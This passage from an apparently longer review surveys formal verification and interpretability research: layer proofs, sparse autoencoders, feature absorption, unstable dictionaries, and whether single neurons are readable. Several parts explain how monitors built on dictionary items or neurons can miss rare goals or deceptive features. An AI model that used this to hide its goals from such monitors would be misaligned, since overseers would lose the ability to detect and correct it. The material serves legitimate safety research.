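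Researchers can prove properties of single layers in larger models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified layers of GPT-2 and of Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. The property they verified limits how far a layer's activations can differ from those of a simpler network that researchers use to interpret the layer. They did not prove anything about the model's output. For each layer, they built a region around the activations produced by a sentence and its variants with synonyms. They could not yet combine these regions into a proof about the whole model because the bounds become too loose from one layer to the next.

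Even better tools could not prove a property that the model lacks. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token in 21% of cases, so no verifier can prove that synonyms never change its predictions.

Memory is another practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) report in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard tools keep all of a network's weights and the slopes of its bounds on a single graphics processor. They adapted two methods for training large models across many processors. More memory lets tools load larger networks but does not tighten the bounds.

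### Networks with memory

All the proofs about language models cover a single step, but a goal usually concerns behaviour over many steps. Suppose the parcel robot's network is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory vector from each moment to the next. To prove that the robot never steers into a rack, a verifier must determine which memory vectors can occur.

A box around the possible vectors, like a box around paraphrases, contains points that never occur in practice, so the verifier may report a collision that can't happen. The box also tends to grow with every step. Replacing the continuous memory with a finite list of states doesn't solve the problem, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

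Marzari and Marchesini therefore settle for a weaker guarantee in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They run the network to collect the memory vectors it produces and train a classifier to recognise similar ones. They then sample vectors that the classifier accepts and estimate how often the network misbehaves. By a standard formula, about 38,000 independent samples are enough to estimate this frequency to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. The estimate can't rule out a failure that occurs once in a million cases, and its accuracy also depends on how well the classifier recognises vectors that can occur.

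### What makes ordinary software easier

Some ordinary software has much stronger guarantees. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof covers about 8,700 lines of code and every possible sequence of requests to the system, assuming that the hardware and a few other components work correctly.

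Proofs about software rarely depend on listing states, so the discreteness of software does little to explain why they succeed. Suppose a program changes entry i of a list with n entries, and first checks that i is at least 0 and less than n. If i has 64 bits, it can take about 18 billion billion values, but the proof that the program never writes outside the list needs only the two inequalities in the check. A proof that bounds the output of a ReLU also uses inequalities instead of individual values. The software proof is short because the programmer wrote the check that guarantees safety into the program.

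The arrangement of a trained network's units can make a proof much harder without changing the network's behaviour. One of the competition's benchmarks comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more ReLUs that can switch on or off while still computing the same function. Both networks are equally continuous, but verification tools have more cases to consider in the rewritten one.

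Engineers can also build a safety rule into a system that contains a continuous network, such as a cap of 0.5 on the robot's speed whenever its distance sensor reads less than one metre. A verifier can prove in one step that the robot obeys this limit, even if the network that chooses the speed has a trillion parameters. The verifier does not need to examine the network, because the sensor reading already has a known meaning. A limit that applies whenever a person is ahead would again depend on a trained detector, such as the "person ahead" probe.

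## Whether features have fixed boundaries

Training a detector requires knowing what to look for, such as "person ahead", so engineers cannot train one for a goal that nobody has thought of. To find features without naming them in advance, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders, which divide a layer's activations into a long list of candidate features. A specification could refer to items on this list, but its meaning would not be fixed if a slightly different procedure produced a different list.

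### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. An encoder turns a layer's activation vector a into a much longer list of strengths, f, and a decoder then tries to restore a from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

The columns of W₂ are directions in activation space, and together they form the dictionary. The restored vector â is a sum of dictionary items, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector b₂. Training minimises

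‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is small if the restored vector is close to the original. The second, the sparsity penalty, is small if the strengths have a small sum, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. A newer type, TopK, has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths, for instance 64 out of 16,384.

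None of this involves words, so researchers have to label the items afterwards. They collect texts that activate an item and ask a language model what the texts have in common. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses a common method to score the resulting label. A language model receives the label and some texts with marked words, and must identify which marked words activate the item. Labels usually come from the texts that activate an item most strongly, so researchers can easily overlook texts that fit the label but don't activate the item.

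### Features that split and features with holes

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues found that items split as dictionaries grow. A small dictionary had one item for base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text. This splitting need not cause trouble, because an engineer who wants to detect base64 can monitor all three items.

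Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a worse problem: a general item stops responding to certain cases because a more specific item responds to them instead. They studied how Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, names the first letter of a word. In a dictionary of about 16,000 items for one of its early layers, item 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its accuracy score, which counts both misses and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not respond to the word "short", even though the model could spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly.

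Item 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, was active instead. Its direction aligned with the probe's only about a fifth as much as item 6510's, but item 1085 was about five times as strong, so it supplied about the same amount of "starts with S". Setting item 1085 to zero hurt the model's spelling of "short" far more than setting any other item to zero. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of item 1085 that lay along the probe's direction, setting the item to zero no longer had much effect. The model had the information about the first letter, but the dictionary had stored it under item 1085 instead of item 6510.

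The sparsity penalty causes this, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the parcel robot's network represents "heading for a restricted area" by the direction (1, 0) and "heading for the battery store" by (0, 1). The battery store is restricted, so the second feature never occurs without the first. The table compares a tidy dictionary, with items (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an absorbing one, with items (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71).

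| Destination | Activations | Active items, tidy dictionary | Active items, absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical store (restricted) | (1, 0) | "restricted" at 1 | "restricted" at 1 |
| Battery store (restricted) | (1, 1) | "restricted" at 1, "battery" at 1 | "battery" at 1.41 |

Both dictionaries restore the activations perfectly. On trips to the battery store, the strengths add up to 2 in the tidy dictionary and only 1.41 in the absorbing one, so training will favour the absorbing one. A monitor that sounds an alarm whenever the "restricted" item is active will catch trips to the chemical store but miss every trip to the battery store. The item's label would look right, because the robot is heading for a restricted area every time it is active. Chanin and colleagues raise the same worry about items that seem to track deceptive behaviour.

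A probe along (1, 0) reads 1 on both trips, so the network's own feature has no hole. The two directions are orthogonal, which rules out interference as the cause, and each feature is either absent or fully present, which rules out continuity. Chanin and colleagues showed the same effect with four made-up features in 50 dimensions. The autoencoder recovered all four exactly when they occurred independently, but it absorbed one of them when another feature occurred only alongside it. The features' directions were fixed throughout, so absorption is not evidence that a model's features lack boundaries.

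Absorption is strong evidence against relying on single items as detectors. Chanin and colleagues found it in all of the several hundred language-model dictionaries they tested, and found more of it in larger and sparser ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, reports that absorption is often partial. The general item still responds, but weakly, so whether a monitor detects the response depends on the monitor's threshold.

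### Different dictionaries for the same layer

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by moving items between dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2. If adding an item from a larger dictionary improved a smaller one's reconstruction, the item captured information the smaller one had missed. Of the 1,536 items in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, including an item for the phrase "make sure".

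Other items in the larger dictionaries each resembled several items from the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate the reason with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six items, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape, but two must be active at a time. With nine items, one for each combination, only one must be active, so the sparsity penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" plus "square" if the dictionary has room. As in the robot's case, the dictionary changes while the network's own features stay the same.

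To test whether the directions in a GPT-2 dictionary can be split into smaller pieces, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary's 49,152 directions. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four pieces from a list of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein became a mixture of science, famous people, German, astronomy and a few other things. A language model that saw only the labels of a direction's pieces picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, so they describe the directions only partly. The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-2 itself uses the pieces in its computation.

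Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. They counted an item as shared if the other dictionary had a matching item within about 45 degrees, which is close in a space where random directions are nearly perpendicular. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 items shared only 30% of them. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, the share was 42%, and after nine training runs, about 35% of a dictionary's items had appeared in no other run. Many of these had good labels, so a researcher with only one dictionary would miss interpretable features.

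How much the dictionaries differ depends on the autoencoders' design and training, even when the model under study stays the same. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK autoencoders did. They also found that agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 items on one layer of GPT-2 to study which items differ between runs. On average, an item reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few items were close to this average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing these unstable items had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. The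 unstable items also tended to concern fragments of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% of the stable items' labels.

The unstable items differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of activation space. Similarly, two people can draw different axes on a sheet of paper, one along the edges and the other along the diagonals, and either set can describe every point on the sheet. In a test with synthetic data, Gerasimov and colleagues found that autoencoders can recover the right region of the space without recovering the individual features that generated the data. An unstable item may therefore belong to a region where the model has definite features that the method can't pick out.

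Unstable items were active less than half as often as stable ones, which is less reassuring for a search for goals. A goal that matters only in rare situations could easily be among the unstable items. Removing it would barely change the model's average predictions, however important it was in those situations.

### Circles, curves and gaps

A dictionary item is a single direction, but language models represent days and months as circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) called a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate of a point on it narrows the other to at most two values.

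To test whether models use these circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of the 144 about months. The researchers then moved the activations to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 day questions correctly, so a model can have this structure without being able to use it for date arithmetic.

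Features arranged on a circle can still have boundaries, because an engineer can specify a range of angles as easily as a threshold along a direction. The boundaries become arbitrary only if activations fill the space between the days of the week. Engels and colleagues found that space mostly empty, although phrases like "very late on Monday" moved the activations a little towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along curves of this kind match distances between the model's outputs, which suggests a continuous scale.

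Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested both suggestions in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states. When they moved activations around the circle in a late layer, the model's behaviour changed smoothly. In layer 2, it hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

Clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train departure time by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large move in another direction changed it by one to two hours, so the model evidently represents the time of day elsewhere. When a sentence could refer to either of two days, the activations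 mostly moved from one of those days towards the centre of the circle, rather than into the gap between them.

The days therefore seem far enough apart that the exact position of a threshold between them doesn't matter. Even for the two closest days, a threshold halfway between them would be 22 degrees from each, more than three times the largest shift that a clock time caused.

In ordinary text, the boundaries between days move, because the words before a day shift all seven positions together. In thousands of excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were scattered by about 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. A detector with fixed boundaries in this plane would often name the wrong day. Gupta and colleagues then put each of the seven days into the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which reduced the scatter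 to 0.23. The boundaries are clear once the shift caused by the context is removed, but a detector needs an estimate of that shift to use them.

Days of the week are already discrete, as Gupta and colleagues point out, so they may be an unusually favourable case. Quantities are different. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve, and a family of dictionary items covers the curve, with each item responding to one stretch of it. Later steps compare the count with the line width and arrange the result so that a flat boundary separates "break the line" from "continue". *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a similar, helix-like curve in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the three dimensions that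 contain it sharply increased the model's line-breaking errors.

The count has no natural point at which a line becomes "nearly full", so an engineer who needs that concept has to choose a threshold, as with the robot's distance to the depot. But the model sets a boundary when it decides whether to break the line. The same network can contain both gradual representations and sharp decisions, and a specification about the decision can use the model's own boundary.

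Curves also explain some of the differences between dictionaries. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and looked at how they handled years, temperatures, colours and other concepts that vary smoothly. Each item typically covered part of a curve. Some of the items for years responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Nobody can say which way of dividing a curve is right, so Bhalla and colleagues expect different training runs to divide it differently. The borders between such items come from the dictionary and aren't evidence of borders in the model.

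### Dictionaries for networks that learned nothing

An item's label can fit well even when the model has not learned the concept. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, labels for the random network scored about as well as labels for the trained one. The difference was clearer in small models. Scores fell nearly to chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

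One possible explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, since any particular word is rare, and a random network passes that structure on. However, in the random networks, most items in every layer responded to one or a few words, while in trained networks, items in later layers responded to a wider variety of words. An autoencoder may also score well without learning much. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues, whose autoencoders scored nearly as well as usual on several tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

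*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the activations still correlated with whether a review was positive. The usual correction for multiple comparisons removes these false correlations, but the paper identifies a deeper problem, non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit the same measurements equally well. For example, dictionaries with different items can reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

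The paper recommends comparing every finding with a randomised network and reporting how uncertain it is. It warns that experiments which edit activations can also mislead, because if a network has several pathways that can each produce a behaviour, different edits can support different accounts of how it works. Still, edits that predictably change a model's answers about weekdays are better evidence than a good label, because they test whether the model uses the feature.

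### Useful units and missing ones

Defenders of sparse autoencoders have responded partly by building better dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the items from many training runs and built new dictionaries from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones and reconstructed the activations about as well. Bhalla and colleagues argue that many negative results come from reading items one at a time. When they grouped items by which ones tend to be active together or to exclude each other, they recovered the curves for temperature and colour, and found a new curve for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They call this a workaround, though, because items that respond to several things make the groups less distinct. One of the five types of sparse autoencoder they tested was a recent design meant to learn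 features at several levels of generality, and it also split curves across many items.

Another reply is that the units only have to be useful. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing its size to suit the task. This works well when an item leads researchers to a hidden goal. If experiments confirm that the goal steers the model's behaviour, it hardly matters that another training run would have missed the item. But failing to find an item for deception doesn't show that the model lacks such a feature. The dictionary may have been too small, the random values that training started from may have led it to miss the feature, or other items may have absorbed it.

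Engineers can write a formal specification about a dictionary item, as they can about a probe, but in both cases a proof is only as good as the detector. In the robot's absorbing dictionary, the "restricted" item is active when the first activation exceeds the second. A proof that the robot slows down whenever this item is active could be correct and still not apply to any trip to the battery store, because the item is inactive on those trips.

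## Whether single neurons carry one meaning

A layer's neurons are part of the model and the same for everyone who studies it, whereas two training runs of a sparse autoencoder can produce different dictionaries for the same layer. If each neuron had one meaning, engineers could refer to neurons in a specification without training a dictionary. Several studies from 2026 suggest that many neurons are readable, at least when they are strongly active, although most researchers long thought that neurons mixed too many meanings to be read this way.

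### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known neuron with more than one meaning is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers usually explained such neurons by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

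Systematic checks were discouraging too. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls two from 2023 in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers at Anthropic rated neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

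Individual neurons still matter in a network's computation because functions such as ReLU act on each one separately. If two neurons receive inputs that sum to 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Along axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector has coordinates (0, 1.41), which ReLU would leave unchanged. The choice of axes therefore affects the result, which makes training more likely to line features up with neurons. The choice of axes in the residual stream has no such effect, because the parts of the model only add vectors to it.

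### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a language model needs for one simple behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" and measured how strongly it preferred the correct verb, "does", to "do". Using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, they ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference. They then kept only the top-ranked neurons, set all others to their average activations, and tested the model on 40 new pairs. Their measure of success was

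faithfulness = (preference with the chosen neurons − preference with none) / (preference of the full model − preference with none)

If the full model scores the correct verb 4 points above the incorrect one, a model with every neuron set to its average scores them equally, and the chosen neurons alone give a 3.8-point difference, the faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95.

The researchers needed only about 200 neurons for nearly perfect faithfulness, roughly as many as when they used sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output vector instead of its neurons' activations. The layer computes these activations first, then mixes them into the output vector that it adds to the residual stream. Using the output coordinates required about 100 times as many parts as using the neurons. A better way of estimating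 each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features.

Neurons also have the advantage of being exact. An autoencoder restores the activations only approximately, and the part it misses has no label.

But a small set of neurons can control a behaviour even if each neuron carries several meanings, since a neuron that affects verbs might also affect something unrelated. Another experiment by Arora and colleagues gives more evidence about meaning. In questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital, they found small groups of neurons that represented individual steps, such as city to state. Changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

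### The two poles of a neuron

In many current language models, a neuron takes two weighted sums of the incoming vector, g and u, and multiplies them after passing g through a smooth curve:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

The curve is close to g when g is large and close to 0 when g is strongly negative, so g acts as a gate. With g = 4, the activation is about 7.9 for u = 2 and about −7.9 for u = −2. With g = −4, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation is only −0.14 for u = 2.

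A neuron of this kind can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers call these its two poles. The positive pole might respond to cats and the negative pole to legal contracts. The neuron then has two unrelated meanings, but each pole has only one, and the sign of the activation shows which one applies.

Cammarata counts poles instead of neurons. He estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

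He attributes most of the remaining mixing to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's meaning spreads during training from one thing to its neighbours. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think it had combined unrelated things at random. Poor tools can create the same impression. One tool reported unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the Titanic. In many of those cases the next word was "boat", but the tool analysed only the preceding words and so missed the connection.

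Even the neuron that fires for both cats and cars may have one meaning. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it. The Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose a neuron in the parcel robot's network outputs 8 at the depot, 3 at the loading bay and 1 in the car park. It has one meaning with a threshold of 5, two related meanings with a threshold of 2, and three meanings with a threshold of 0.5. The figure also depends on what counts as one meaning, for instance whether similar idioms in two languages count as one or two. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and thinks the exact figure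 matters less than why different meanings share a neuron. In the samples he examined more closely, he found that about 97% of strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small.

### Dropping the weak activations

A threshold is easier to defend if the activations below it have little effect on the model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Their paper is a more rigorous follow-up to Cammarata's essay, but not an independent check, because he is a coauthor and the others also work at Goodfire.

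The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each MLP layer contains many small networks (experts) and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations for each token, about 7.8%, and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, which measures prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but found that these usually had only a few modes.

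AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested what a language model could do with only that description. It could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's strong activations word by word, and putting these estimates into the model containing the neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Finally, it could write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

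The first test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 1% of passages, and the language model misclassifies 5% of the active passages and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 passages, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one in six flagged passages will be right. The second test is more convincing. Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible labels even for random networks, but a description that helps restore a trained model's predictions must capture something the model uses.

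### What a neuron adds

All these studies judge a neuron partly by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, focus on what it adds to the residual stream. Each neuron has a fixed vector w and adds its activation times w to the stream, whatever activated it. Its positive and negative poles therefore add vectors in opposite directions along w.

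One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributes the word "John" in both cases, through its negative pole, although the inputs that activate it mix computer security with the Bible. An automatic description of those inputs doesn't mention "John".

To find out what a vector contributes, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a method from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The calculation, which Elie describes in *J-space, open models*, starts by shifting the residual stream slightly at one layer and recording how the final layer changes. Averaging over many texts gives a matrix J, which represents the layer's typical influence on the final layer. If U is the matrix that turns the final layer's vector into a score for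 each token, then

change in token scores ≈ U J (activation × w)

The tokens whose scores a neuron raises most show what it contributes. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

This 1% is not directly comparable to the roughly 10% of poles that Cammarata does not count as having one main job. The "John" neuron would pass Shone and Dunlap's test because it adds a single concept, even though unrelated topics activate it. The J-lens also describes every contribution in words, so it could miss an effect that no single word expresses, such as making the model more cautious.

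Which kind of meaning matters depends on the engineer's purpose. Suppose a neuron in the parcel robot's network is active when the battery is low or a corridor is blocked, and makes the robot slow down in either case. An engineer can use the neuron's effect to explain why the robot slowed down, but can't use the neuron to detect low batteries, because it also responds to blocked corridors.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both criteria. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped auditors looking for hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

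### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons matter, but only in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep active per token for loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons for every token.

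In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many per token.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
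| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers don't contradict the claim that most neurons are readable, because inneratom-ai counted neurons without checking what they mean. It has announced a second study to test the 90% estimate. But the counts limit how useful readable neurons are, since a full explanation of one predicted token in the largest Gemma 3 model might have to cover 286,000 neurons.

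Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because their task was much smaller. They held all the other neurons at their average activations, and the 200 had to preserve only the model's preference between two forms of a verb. Here the other neurons were set to zero, and those that remained had to preserve the model's predictions in general. An engineer may therefore need far fewer neurons to explain one decision than to explain everything the model does.

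The experts in a mixture-of-experts model may also look sparser than they are. inneratom-ai points out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

The router can also make neurons look selective. A neuron that receives only legal text will seem to respond specifically to legal words, however it would respond to other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. So much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the text. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the router's choice depends much less on the token itself.

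### The choice of texts

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters argues that the findings about neurons depend on the texts used in the experiments. Safety researchers mostly want to understand models in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there. The post proposes tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, strange tokens that trigger odd behaviour, developers' instructions to the model, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also suggests that an explanation of a neuron should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

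As with the unstable dictionary items, an average over ordinary text can hide a rare effect. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to an unusual behaviour, and removing the weak activations multiplies the loss on those tokens by ten. If the loss on the other tokens stays the same, the average rises by only 0.09%, far less than the 2.9% that Tigges and colleagues measured. Their experiment shows that weak activations matter little for typical predictions, but a goal that the model pursues only in unusual circumstances could still depend on them.

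### Reactions to the essay

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* summarises the reaction to Cammarata's essay, which attracted wide attention and some sharp criticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would give outsiders an unrealistic impression of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda disputes the claim that most neurons are readable.

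Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far. He said that the news is good but not a complete solution, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter. The paper by Tigges and colleagues, published three weeks later, partly answers Potts because it tests the idea by changing activations and measuring the effects. It does less to answer Hilton, because even if 90% of poles have a function that someone can state in a sentence, researchers may know almost nothing about how thousands of them work together to produce an answer.

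### What readable neurons would settle

If most neurons are readable, continuity does not force a network to mix unrelated features. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 supports this more directly than the studies of language models do. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements but kept its size and training data the same. Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of the original network, but 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret after retraining. The activations were continuous in both versions, so continuity can't explain the difference.

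He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of combining unrelated ones. These results rest on one researcher's judgement of what counts as readable, in an essay he calls a working hypothesis. Image classifiers are also much simpler than language models.

Readable neurons would also give a continuous network natural units, which sparse autoencoders don't reliably provide. An engineer could write a specification about a particular neuron, and retraining an autoencoder wouldn't change which neuron it refers to. A newly trained model would still need its own list of neurons. The neurons' meanings would also have no sharp boundaries, because weaker activations gradually extend to related things, so the engineer would have to choose a threshold.

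The model's goal might not appear on the list. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. A goal could also be spread across many neurons. Suppose the parcel robot's network has perfectly readable neurons for "depot sign", "blue door" and "turn left". Whether the robot is heading for the depot or the blue door depends on how strongly the first two neurons influence the third, and on what the rest of the network does when the sign and the door are in different places, so an engineer could not tell from the labels alone which of the two the robot will follow.

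## Replacing a network with a simpler description and proving the fit

Labels for single neurons leave out how the neurons' activations work together. Researchers can test a fuller account by replacing part of the network with a simpler description, running the rest unchanged and measuring how often the behaviour stays the same. They have done this for some language model tasks, but the results cover only the inputs they tried. Proofs that a description fits on every input exist only for very small networks.

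### Telling "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats"

If a network represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word, it would lose the word order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum.

In 1987, Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. It treats a sentence as a set of fillers (the words), each paired with a role such as subject or object. Each filler and each role has a vector. Multiplying every entry of a filler's vector by every entry of its role's vector gives a grid of numbers, their tensor product. The sentence's representation is the sum of these grids.

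Suppose the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). The table leaves out "chase", which has the same role in both sentences, and shows each grid as two rows.

| Sentence | Subject grid | Object grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (2, 2), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (3, −3) | (3, 1), (4, −2) |
| dogs chase cats | (1, 1), (3, 3) | (2, −2), (1, −1) | (3, −1), (4, 2) |

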